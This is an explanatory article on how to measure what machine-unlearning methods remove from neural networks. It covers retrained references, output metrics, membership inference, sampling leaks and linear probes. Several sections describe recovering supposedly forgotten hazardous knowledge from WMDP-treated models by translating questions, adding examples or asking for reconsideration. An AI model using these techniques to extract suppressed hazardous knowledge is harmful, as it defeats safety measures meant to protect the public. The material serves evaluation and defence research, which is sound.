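# How to measure what a forgetting method removes from a neural network

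## What forgetting methods do and what they are measured against

A forgetting method alters a trained neural network to make it lose chosen information. Research on such methods is called machine unlearning. Much of the demand for it comes from privacy law, which lets people have their data deleted. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, point out that deleting a record from a database is not enough if a model has already memorised it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give two further reasons for unlearning, which are copyright disputes and knowledge that could help people with malicious aims. Networks also lose information by accident when later training overwrites earlier training, and some researchers deliberately wipe part of a network so that it will learn better afterwards.

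After applying any forgetting method, we can ask whether the information still reaches the network's outputs, whether someone can easily recover it, and whether the network can still learn new tasks. A network can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, it may stop giving a certain answer but give it again after a few minutes of training, or it may lose the answer permanently along with much of its ability to learn.

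### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and they hold what the network has learned from its training data. Large models have billions of them. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes, and they change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed until someone trains the network again. The last step is the output layer. In an image classifier, it has one unit per class, and the highest-scoring unit gives the prediction. In a language model, it gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word.

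Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so training takes many small steps in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that already works, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Most forgetting methods fine-tune a network to remove something it has learned.

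### The methods

The original model is the network before the forgetting method changes it. The forget set is the data whose influence the method should remove, and the retain set is the data on which the network should keep its performance.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It takes steps that raise the loss on the forget set, so that the correct answers become less likely. Used alone it tends to wreck the network, because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the reversed gradient also disrupts knowledge that has nothing to do with the forget set. Gradient difference adds a counterweight. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write its loss as

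Loss = −Loss(forget set) + α · Loss(retain set)

where α sets how much the retain set counts. With α = 0 the formula is plain gradient ascent. A related method works by subtraction: developers fine-tune a copy of the model on the forget set, note how its weights moved, and subtract that movement from the original weights.

Another family of methods trains the model in the ordinary way but changes the answers it learns from. For an image classifier, developers assign random labels to the images in the forget set and fine-tune the model on them. For language models, Deeb and Roger rewrote each wrong option of a multiple-choice question as a statement and trained the model on those statements. Other methods train on refusals such as "I don't know", or on copies of the original text with the identifying names replaced.

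Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a network so that its activations in chosen layers move towards random noise when the input concerns the unwanted subject and stay near their original values otherwise. The later layers then receive noise instead of usable information. Barez and colleagues cite work that attributes a significant part of RMU's effect to this noise rather than to a loss of the underlying knowledge.

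Developers can also delete a classifier's output unit for a class. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) calls this "hiding". The name is fair because every weight below the output layer stays the same.

Resetting gives some or all of the weights new starting values. Shrinking multiplies weights by a factor below one to reduce their influence. Developers usually use both to restore plasticity, a network's ability to learn new tasks with further training. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller, 2024) describes a wider body of work in which forgetting and relearning help a network to generalise. Developers can also target particular information with such changes. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that score as especially important to the forget set, and Golatkar and colleagues add random noise,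 mostly to weights that matter little for the retained data.

The remaining option is to leave the data out of training. For a finished model, that means retraining from scratch, unless its developers planned ahead. A scheme called SISA splits the training data into parts and stores checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network, trained on different parts. After a deletion request, developers only need to retrain from a checkpoint made without the deleted data. Qiu and colleagues say such schemes offer verifiable guarantees, but the schemes don't help with a model already trained in the normal way.

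A network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses its accuracy on the first, an accidental form of forgetting known as catastrophic forgetting. Golatkar and colleagues warn that information about the earlier data may still be accessible from the weights. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) partly supports this warning. In its experiments, models learned a grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. The deleted rules soon faded from the outputs, but for some time afterwards the models relearned most of them much faster than a network starting from random weights. This advantage disappeared with longer fine-tuning. A learner can also lose knowledge without any immediate change in performance, as Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Forgetting is Everywhere*.

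### The retrained reference

A network can still classify much of the forget set correctly after successful forgetting. Golatkar and colleagues tried to make classifiers forget 100 images of a single class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained from scratch without those 100 images still classified about four in five of them correctly, because they had seen many other images of that class. A method that pushed the error to 100% would have gone too far. It might even have made the 100 images easier to pick out, since no ordinary network gets them all wrong.

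The proper standard is therefore a network trained without the forget set. In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) write the original model as A(D), where A is the training procedure and D is the full dataset. If S is the forget set, the retrained reference is A(D \ S), the result of the same procedure on everything except S. A forgetting method works better the closer it gets to that result.

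A single retrained network is an unreliable reference, however. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so each run (or "seed") produces a slightly different network. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the reference networks' average error on the 100 images was 19.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across only three runs. A gap of a few points between a treated network and a single retrained one could easily be due to chance.

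Triantafillou and colleagues, who ran a 2023 unlearning competition with nearly 1,200 teams, therefore compare two groups. They retrain many networks without the forget set, apply the forgetting method to many original models, and check how well an attacker could tell the groups apart. Their formal criterion has two parameters, ε and δ. For any set R of possible weights it requires

Pr[retrained network in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[treated network in R] + δ

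and the same with the two networks swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the forgetting is exact.

The result of a forgetting method also depends on the original model it starts from, and this usually makes scores vary more than they do among retrained networks. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and applied several forgetting methods to each. With a corrected version of SSD, accuracy on a forgotten class had a standard deviation of roughly 21 percentage points across the original models, while with random labels it hardly varied. Researchers who start from only one trained model cannot measure this variation. Repeating SSD on that model doesn't help, because it produces the same result every time.

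Retraining models to serve as references is feasible for small image classifiers but rarely for large language models. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the training data and to outside auditors' lack of access to proprietary datasets. Retraining a group of models multiplies the computation required. A common workaround is to fine-tune a finished language model on invented facts and then try to make it forget some of them. The reference is then the same finished model, fine-tuned only on the rest. Lanyon and colleagues report that one such fine-tuning run on a small Llama model took about ten minutes. However, this setup is less realistic. Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on facts from fine-tuning may make forgetting look more robust than it is for facts from the original training, which matter most in practice.

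### Suppression and removal

Suppressed information is still in the network but does not show in the outputs, while removed information is no longer in the weights. Golatkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that recognises handwritten digits and has lost its output for the digit 9. It can no longer answer "9", but it may still contain everything it learned about nines.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or suppress it. It describes suppression as the more pragmatic aim, because true removal often means modifying all the weights, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model. But a method meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it. Barez and colleagues judge that methods based on fine-tuning or basic weight adjustments typically mask capabilities without eliminating them.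 For example, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that training only the later part of a network can silence a feature while the part that computes it stays fixed. For image classifiers, *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) treats it as a sign of suppression if the network recognizes a forgotten class again once researchers restore that class's features inside the network.

A precise definition of removal comes from Deeb and Roger. Take a question that general knowledge cannot settle, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Now imagine two worlds, one for each answer, with training data that differ accordingly. Developers in each world train a model and apply the same forgetting method. If the method removes the fact, the final weights give no clue as to which world they came from. They may differ through the randomness of training, but not in any way that depends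 on the answer. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after forgetting. Removal then means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty about Y is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. The mutual information is one bit if Y can be determined with certainty from the weights. It is zero if a person who could inspect every weight, with unlimited skill and computing power, would do no better than guessing.

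This standard is demanding because it rules out every possible way of reading the fact from the weights, while an output test tries only one. The definition covers only questions that are practically impossible to guess, because a model can use general knowledge to answer a guessable question correctly without having kept the fact. No one can compute the quantity directly for a real model. Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others, but this doesn't provide a guarantee. The definition also doesn't require the network to remain useful. Golatkar and colleagues observe that setting all the weights to a constant trivially satisfies their own, closely related definition.

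### An example: forgetting trucks

Suppose an image classifier recognises vehicles and animals, and its developers must make it forget the class "truck". They could delete the truck output unit, reset every weight to a random value, or retrain the classifier from scratch without pictures of trucks.

| Operation | Does "truck" still reach the outputs? | Can someone recover it cheaply? | Can the network learn new tasks? | Retained classes |
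|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the truck unit | No | Yes | As well as before | Kept |
| Reset every weight | No better than chance | No | Like a new network | Lost |
| Retrain without trucks | No | Nothing to recover, but trucks may be quick to learn | Like any trained network | Kept |

Resetting a network, deleting its output unit for trucks, and retraining it without trucks all leave it unable to recognise trucks, so a test of truck recognition alone cannot tell them apart. Accuracy on the other classes identifies the reset network, but deletion and retraining still give similar results. After the deletion, the network labels a picture of a truck as a car or whichever other class scores highest, but its earlier layers still compute all the features that used to distinguish trucks from cars. Adding a new output unit and training it on a few truck pictures will probably restore the class.

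Resetting every weight fully meets the definition of removal, but the network can no longer classify anything. Its plasticity, or ability to learn afterwards, depends on the new values. With fresh random weights, it can learn as well as any new network. Setting all the weights to one constant would erase just as much but leave almost no plasticity, because the units within a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same updates, so they could never learn to detect different features.

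Retraining gives the result that developers want, but it takes as much computation as training from scratch. It also doesn't guarantee that a recovery test will fail. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to bring back forgotten classes by adjusting only the output layer, without using any real images, and partly succeeded even on retrained networks that had never seen the class. Features learned from other classes make this possible. Wheels and windscreens help to identify cars and buses, for example, so a network that has never seen a truck already computes much of what it needs to recognise one. The paper therefore compares every treated network with a reference retrained without the same class, and counts only the excess recovery as evidence that something of the original training remains.

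## Testing whether the information still appears in the outputs

The most direct test of a forgetting method is to question the treated network about the forget set and score its answers. Qiu and colleagues sort the metrics for what a language model remembers into ten categories, and two metrics can give different results for the same network. The wording and language of the questions, the number of attempts and the earlier conversation can also change the score.

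### Scoring an answer

Forget-set accuracy is the share of forget-set examples that the network gets right:

Accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here N is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the network's answer to input xᵢ, yᵢ is the correct answer, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. A network that answers 100 of 400 questions correctly scores 25%.

Accuracy suits image classifiers and multiple-choice questions, where an answer is either right or wrong. Written answers can be partly right, so scoring them requires finer metrics. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) collects the main ones in one software framework.

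Suppose a language model has learned the invented sentence "The novelist Varga moved to Lisbon in 1984" as the answer to a question about where and when Varga moved. Its developers then apply a forgetting method that trains the model on a false answer, Madrid. The retrained reference is a model that was never trained on the sentence. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word counts as one token, the sentence has eight.

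The probability of the correct answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, one after another:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose all three models give the six ordinary words a probability close to one, so that only "Lisbon" and "1984" noticeably affect the product. The original model gives each of them 0.9, for a product of 0.81. The treated model gives "Lisbon" 0.03 but then gives "1984" 0.6 after "Lisbon", for a product of 0.018. The reference model gives them 0.03 and 0.02, for a product of 0.0006. Products shrink as answers get longer, so a fair comparison needs answers of similar length or a correction for length.

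ROUGE measures the overlap between the words a model writes and the words of the correct answer. One common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the correct answer. If the treated model writes "The novelist Varga moved to Madrid in 1979", it matches six of the correct answer's eight words and scores 0.75, although the city and the year are both wrong. Dorna and colleagues warn about this problem.

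Exact memorization is the share of tokens that the model would predict correctly if it had all the correct tokens before them:

EM = (1/|y|) · Σₖ 1[the model's top choice after x and y₁ … yₖ₋₁ is yₖ]

The treated model misses only "Lisbon". It gets "1984" right, because for that position the tester supplies "Lisbon". Its score is 7/8, or 0.88.

Extraction strength depends on how much of the answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If k is the smallest number of tokens that is enough,

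ES = 1 − k/|y|

The original model produces the whole sentence without help, so k = 0 and the score is 1. The treated model gets the sixth word wrong unless the tester supplies it. Given "The novelist Varga moved to Lisbon", it correctly adds "in 1984", so k = 6 and the score is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. The reference model fails to produce the year even when given the first seven words, so k = 8 and the score is 0.

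The truth ratio compares a reworded correct answer with a similar but false one:

Truth ratio = p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(false))

For example, the original model gives "Varga's new home was Lisbon" a probability of 0.90 and "Varga's new home was Madrid" a probability of 0.01, so the ratio of the first probability to the sum of both is 0.99. The treated model gives them 0.03 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.10. The reference model gives both 0.03, a ratio of 0.50.

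| Metric | Original model | Treated model | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correct? | Yes | No | No |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.81 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exact memorization | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Extraction strength | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Truth ratio | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Accuracy and ROUGE-L don't distinguish the treated model from the reference, but exact memorization and extraction strength do, because the treated model retains the year. The truth ratio reveals a different fault in the treated model, which gives Madrid a far higher probability than a model with no knowledge of Varga would.

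A second version of the truth ratio comes from TOFU, a widely used benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. This version divides the smaller of the two probabilities by the larger, so a model with no preference scores 1 and a model with a strong preference in either direction scores close to 0. In the example, the original model scores 0.01, the treated model 0.11 and the reference 1. TOFU then uses a statistical test to compare the treated model's distribution of ratios over the forget set with the reference's, and calls the result forget quality.

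### Why zero is not the target

In the table, the reference scores 0.75 on both ROUGE-L and exact memorization, because anyone who knows English can produce most of the sentence from the question. The target is the reference's score, whatever it is, as it was for the CIFAR-10 images used by Golatkar and colleagues.

Dorna and colleagues show that a method can score too high on forgetting. They applied eight methods to a model trained on TOFU and combined four of the metrics into a forgetting score, where a higher value means less remaining knowledge. The retrained reference scored 0.31. Gradient difference scored 0.97, but it got just 0.003 out of 1 on a privacy score that measures closeness to the reference. The best method overall was SimNPO, a milder relative of gradient ascent, whose forgetting score of 0.32 was almost the same as the reference's.

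Many studies nonetheless treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better. Liang and Li (2025) do so in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, which compares ordinary image classifiers with "grokked" ones, trained far beyond the point where they fit their data. In one experiment, they tried to make a small classifier forget 15% of the images in two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With one method, accuracy on those images was 25.07% for the ordinary network and 3.70% for the grokked one, which they count as an improvement. But random guessing among ten classes would give 10%, and a retrained network would probably have recognised many of the missing images, because the other 85% of the images in the two classes stayed in the training data. The 3.70% score suggests that the method pushed the network away from the right answers, which requires information about what those answers are. Such a low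 score is also a privacy risk, because it makes the deleted images easy to identify.

### Inferring what the training data contained

In a membership inference test, an attacker uses the network's output for an example to guess whether that example was in the training data. The simplest attack uses the loss, which is usually lower on training examples. Other attacks use only the least probable tokens in a text, or adjust for how repetitive the text is.

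To score an attack, the tester needs the forget set and a holdout set, which is similar data that the network has never trained on. The usual score is the AUC:

AUC = Pr[a random forget-set example looks more like training data than a random holdout example]

An AUC of 1 means the attack separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance. Liang and Li therefore give 50% as the target for the attack's accuracy. An AUC well below 0.5 is also bad. If a method raises the loss on the forget set far above the loss on unseen data, the attacker can reverse the guesses and turn an AUC of 0.1 into 0.9.

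The holdout set must closely resemble the forget set. If the forget set contains older news articles and the holdout set newer ones, an attack can succeed by detecting dates. Dorna and colleagues created more fictional authors with the same prompts that produced the originals, which is only possible with artificial data. Other benchmarks correct for a poor match by comparing the AUC with that of the retrained reference.

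A single threshold for all examples makes for a weak attack, because some examples are naturally easier than others. U-LiRA, which Liang and Li list among the more advanced tests, makes a separate judgement for each example. The tester trains many networks with the example and then applies the forgetting method to it, and trains many others without the example. For each group, the tester records the outputs on that example and fits a bell curve to them. Given the output s of the network under test, the attack computes

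Λ = p(s | trained on the example, then treated) / p(s | never trained on it)

Suppose networks that never trained on a certain image give its correct class an average confidence of about 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while treated networks average 0.70 with the same spread. A network that gives 0.70 is then about 260 times more likely to belong to the treated group. A simple attack would miss this difference because 0.70 is a normal confidence for unseen images in general. The test requires many training runs, so it is practical for small classifiers but very expensive for large language models.

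A chance-level result from any of these attacks does not prove removal, because a stronger attack might still succeed. An average can also hide a few badly exposed examples. If an attack identifies 1% of the forget set with certainty and can do nothing with the rest, its AUC is only 0.505. Membership inference also tests only whether a particular example was in the training data. A model could show no sign of having been trained on a certain biography and still output every fact in it, having learned them from other training data.

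### Taking many samples

Most benchmarks test language models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In everyday use, software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a suppressed answer with a small probability will eventually appear. If it appears in 5% of responses, the chance that it appears at least once in 64 responses is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

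Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turn this into a metric. They score each response between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten answer it reveals, using ROUGE or another metric, and define

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

which is the expected score of the most revealing of k responses. Drawing k responses and taking the highest score would give a noisy estimate. They therefore draw a larger number n and average over every possible selection of k. When each response either leaks or does not, and c of the n responses leak, the estimate is

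1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 leaks in 200 responses, for example, leak@10 is about 0.41.

In tests on three benchmarks, leak@k rose sharply with k for almost every method and setting. Reisizadeh and colleagues' explanation is that once the model happens to sample the first token of a forgotten answer, the remaining tokens often follow with high confidence. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same as under greedy decoding, so a greedy test can still be useful for choosing between methods, even though it understates how much each one leaks.

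These scores also need a baseline, so the informative quantity is how far a treated model's leak@k exceeds the retrained model's at the same k. For example, one question in the study is about the new number of a Polish bus route, formerly 666, and the correct answer is 669. Under greedy decoding, three treated models wrote irrelevant text, but each gave 669 in at least one of 64 responses. The model retrained without the article did too. Numbers close to 666 are obvious guesses, and 64 attempts allow for many of them, so the leak in this case is not evidence that a forgetting method failed.

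### Changing the wording or the language

Small changes to a question can also bring forgotten answers back. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods, RMU and LLMU, on two language models, Llama and Zephyr. LLMU here combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text. The material was partly general biology from Wikipedia and partly from WMDP. WMDP is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. After treatment, every model scored below 20% on its test. Doshi and Stickland then reworded the questions, translated them, or put five answered questions on another subject before them.

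The table shows the most effective change in four cases, with accuracy over all questions and over only those that the model answered.

| Treated model and material | Change to the question | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, answered questions | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with LLMU, general biology | Five chemistry examples | 11.7% → 39.6% | 57.2% → 64.3% | 69.6% |
| Llama with LLMU, WMDP biology | Hindi | 3.0% → 37.4% | 59.4% → 48.6% | 71.0% |
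| Llama with LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Farsi | 1.0% → 17.8% | 51.4% → 46.8% | 46.6% |
| Llama with RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | Technical terms removed | 6.0% → 16.4% | 33.6% → 27.4% | 46.6% |

Doshi and Stickland report the Farsi result as an increase of 1750%. The result is informative even though 17.8% is below the 25% that guessing gives on four options, because the 25% applies only to a model that always answers. Judging from the figures, this model answered about 2% of the questions in English and 38% in Farsi. Of the Farsi questions it answered, it got almost half right, about the same rate as the original model. The knowledge was evidently still there, and the treatment had mainly stopped the model from giving valid answers.

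The RMU result in the last row, by contrast, is poor evidence of hidden knowledge. Removing technical terms made the model answer about 60% of the questions instead of 18%, but its accuracy on those was close to guessing, so almost the whole increase in correct answers came from answering more often. The table also shows the best result from many attempts, which makes recovery look somewhat larger than it would in a fresh test. Attackers can also search systematically for prompts that get around a forgetting method.

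Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment on translation in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, taught models the invented facts in one language, made them forget 1% of the authors in one language, and asked about those authors in all five. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, so that correct answers were not penalised for their wording.

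A Qwen model that had learned facts in English scored 93 out of 100 on English questions about the ones to be forgotten. Applying the forgetting method in English cut that score by 90 points, but applying it in Chinese cut the score by only 7, and in German by 17. Forgetting carried over more in some other language pairs. When the model had learned the facts in Turkish, for example, forgetting in English lowered its Turkish score from 99 to 44. Developers who apply a forgetting method in one language and test it only in that language could therefore miss most of what remains.

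Scores also depend on the language of the answer. Before any forgetting, the model that learned in English scored only 11 on German questions. When it was told to reply in English, its score on the same questions rose by 61 points. A low score in another language may show only that the model has trouble expressing the fact in that language.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Most forget sets consist of separate statements, but a model can use a fact without stating it. A multi-hop question requires the model to combine several facts. To answer "Which river flows through the city that Varga moved to?", a model must connect Varga with Lisbon and Lisbon with the Tagus. A model that no longer answers when asked directly where Varga moved may still answer this question. If the forgetting method mostly changes how the model responds to the name "Varga", the model may also still answer questions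 that use an alias, such as a pen name under which Varga published.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, a 2026 benchmark, tests both consistency on multi-hop questions and resistance to recovery. *Breaking Chains* (2024) proposes a remedy that works outside the network. A language model splits each multi-hop question into simple ones, the original model answers them in order, and a filter compares them with a stored list of forgotten facts. This may keep an answer from reaching the user, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so it is suppression in the terms used here.

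A fact can also follow from other facts that the model is supposed to keep. If the model still has the information that Varga's sister moved to Lisbon in 1984 and that the two sisters moved together, it can infer when Varga moved there without the original sentence. Wei, Niu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Really Forget?*, 2025) test for this by collecting related facts from the model into a network of linked statements, each with a confidence score. They then use another language model, calibrated against human judgements, to assess whether the forgotten fact follows from those statements. They found that the usual tests overestimate forgetting.

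Whether such an inference counts as a failure depends on the aim. If the aim is to match a model retrained without the forget set, the inference is not a failure when the connecting facts belong to the retain set, because the retrained model would support it too. If the aim is to keep the fact from users, it matters little where the answer came from. It also matters whether the tested model or the judge makes the inference, because a capable judge may draw a conclusion that the tested model would never reach by itself.

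### Asking again in a conversation

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) examines what happens to forgotten knowledge when users question a chatbot's answers, as they often do. Pan and Wang applied gradient ascent, RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO) to Llama and Zephyr. NPO resembles gradient ascent but limits how far the model moves from its original state. Each model answered the biology questions in WMDP, then got a second chance under one of three conditions. In the first, the tester told the model when its answer was wrong. In the second, the tester also removed the wrong option. In the third, the tester asked the model to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right.

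| Llama model | First answer | Told it was wrong | Wrong option also removed | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 83.0% | 83.1% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 41.5% |
| NPO with retain-set training | 25.4% | 70.9% | 70.9% | 52.8% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 31.9% | 53.8% | 26.8% |
| Random guessing | 25% | Up to 50% | 50% | 25% |

The first two conditions give the model information, so even a model without any knowledge would improve. Random guessing gets 25% right at first and then a third of the remaining 75% on a second guess with the wrong option removed, for a total of 50%. The 75.7% for gradient ascent is still well above that baseline.

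Asking the model to reconsider is the cleanest of the three tests because it adds no information about the answer. Random guessing still scores 25%, and the original model did slightly worse when asked to reconsider. But after NPO with retain-set training, asking the model to reconsider raised its accuracy from 25.4% to 52.8%, so a simple follow-up could still recover much of the knowledge. The effect was smaller in Zephyr, where the follow-up raised accuracy only from 24.9% to 28.9% after gradient ascent.

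RMU resisted recovery much better, but Pan and Wang doubt that this reflects deeper removal. Even when told that its answer was wrong, the Llama model changed only 18% of its wrong answers, which they describe as rigidity. Rigidity cannot be the whole explanation, because when the model's first option was removed and it had to choose again, it was right only 36.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. This test therefore found little accessible knowledge, though more may remain in the weights. Pan and Wang also found that applying the other methods more strongly reduced recovery but made models less likely to change any answer.

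In a second experiment, the model had a conversation of several turns before receiving one final question. The earlier turns contained either WMDP questions or unrelated ones, in multiple-choice or open form, and a simulated user confirmed or corrected every reply. For Llama, all four kinds of conversation brought back some of the forgotten knowledge, even open questions on an unrelated subject. For Zephyr, recovery depended mainly on the multiple-choice format and was stronger when the content was related. The unrelated conversations are better evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because corrections about sociology could not have taught it the forgotten subject, as corrections to other WMDP questions might have.

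### Multiple-choice and written answers

Much of the evidence above comes from multiple-choice tests, which record only the option a model selects. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) compares twelve forgetting methods on the biology part of WMDP, using both multiple-choice accuracy and a score for written answers. The second score is the share of written answers that a separate language model classifies as implying the correct answer.

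Two methods with the same multiple-choice accuracy could have very different scores for written answers. NPO and RMU reduced accuracy to 28% and 27%, close to guessing. Fan and colleagues found that NPO had lowered the underlying scores for options A to D to nearly the same value, while RMU had changed their order. In one example, both models picked the same wrong option, but when writing an answer, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model produced a grammatical phrase unrelated to the question. Both would count as successful forgetting in a test based only on the preferred option.

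By contrast, methods that train a model to refuse looked weak on multiple-choice questions, where the test still records which option the model prefers. Their results varied much more on written answers, where the best of them used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer.

The format also affected the measured damage. NPO and RMU had similar average scores across three multiple-choice tests of general ability, although NPO scored 46% and RMU 60% on one of them, MMLU. NPO did much worse than RMU at following instructions and solving written mathematics problems. Developers who use only multiple-choice tests may therefore miss damage to a model's ability to write.

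The written test also has limits. Before each question, Fan and colleagues showed the model two sample answers, each giving a letter and its option, to keep its reply within A to D. This makes scoring more reliable, but the test still differs from free conversation. A low score can also mean that the model has lost the fact or that it can no longer write a sensible sentence. The retrained reference would normally write a coherent answer, even if it was wrong, so testers need to check fluency as well as correctness.

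### What output tests can establish

A single leak can disprove a claim of forgetting if the answer is hard to guess and the retrained reference does not produce it just as often. A long, exact passage from a deleted document easily meets both conditions, but the bus number does not.

No number of clean results can prove that the information is gone. If a tester draws 200 responses to a question and finds no leak, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 10,000 users asking the same question would see about 150 leaks. More samples without a leak lower this limit, but only for that wording, language and conversation. A network that never leaked under any prompt could still hold the information, like the classifier without its truck unit, and a test of the network's internals could find it.

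## Testing what remains in the internal representations

Testers look for information that no longer shows in the outputs by running examples through the treated network and recording the activations in a chosen layer. These activations are the network's internal representation of each example. The tests require access to the network's internals, and they do not change the weights in any layer below the output layer.

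### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something about the input from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each class c a score that is only a weighted sum of those activations:

score(c) = w(c) · h(x) + b(c)

Here h(x) is the list of activations for input x, and w(c) and b(c) are the probe's adjustable numbers. The probe predicts the class with the highest score.

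To test whether a treated classifier still represents trucks, developers freeze its weights, run labelled pictures of trucks and other classes through it, and record the activations. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations, and measure its accuracy on truck pictures not used in training. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 512 activations just before its output layer. A ten-class probe on them has 5,130 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the network, so the probe depends heavily on features the network already computes.

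The probe needs labelled examples of both the forgotten and the retained material. *DECAF* (2026) objects that this data may be unavailable and that training a probe adds work. New pictures of a forgotten class will work, but there may be no substitute for one person's records, which developers may no longer have after complying with a deletion request.

A high score can also mean that the probe learned the task by itself. Testing the probe on new pictures rules out memorisation of the training pictures, and probing a network with random weights shows how much the architecture contributes. The most important control is the retrained reference, probed with the same data and settings. Only the amount by which the treated network's score exceeds the reference's score is evidence that the treated network kept something, as in the class-recovery test by Dehghani and colleagues.

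In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) report both numbers. They made image classifiers forget whole classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 200 classes. The table shows four of the methods they tested. SalUn trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. SCRUB trains the network to move its outputs away from the original model's on the forget set while matching them on other data. NegGrad+ is a version of gradient difference. All four methods reduced output accuracy on the forgotten classes to between 0% and 5.5%.

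| Probe accuracy on forgotten classes | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 66.1% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 67.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| Retrained reference | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% | 30.4% |

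On CIFAR-10, the probe identified the forgotten class much better from the random-label network than from the reference, so the random-label network had probably kept something of its original training. SCRUB's score of 74.8% is high but still below the reference's, so it is not evidence of retention. With one class missing from CIFAR-100, the reference scored higher than every treated network and even the original model, so the probe could not detect retention there. The clearest evidence of retention comes from Tiny-ImageNet, where the treated networks scored at least 24 points above the reference.

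Gao and colleagues instead take the reference's high scores to mean that a forgetting method can do better than retraining if it leaves features that are less useful for recognising the forgotten class. They propose tying each class's output weights to the average activations for that class, so that a method cannot suppress a class by changing the output layer alone. In the most extreme CIFAR-10 result, this lowered probe accuracy to 31.2%, compared with 77.4% for the reference, while accuracy on the retained classes was 91.8%. This makes the class harder to restore, but it also makes the network unlike any network trained without the class, so whether it is an improvement depends on the aim.

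### Refitting the output layer

Testers can also discard the network's output layer and train a new one while keeping the other layers frozen. This is equivalent to training a linear probe on the last layer before the output, and it needs the same data and the same retrained control. It also produces a working classifier, whose accuracy shows how much performance a person could restore without changing the other layers.

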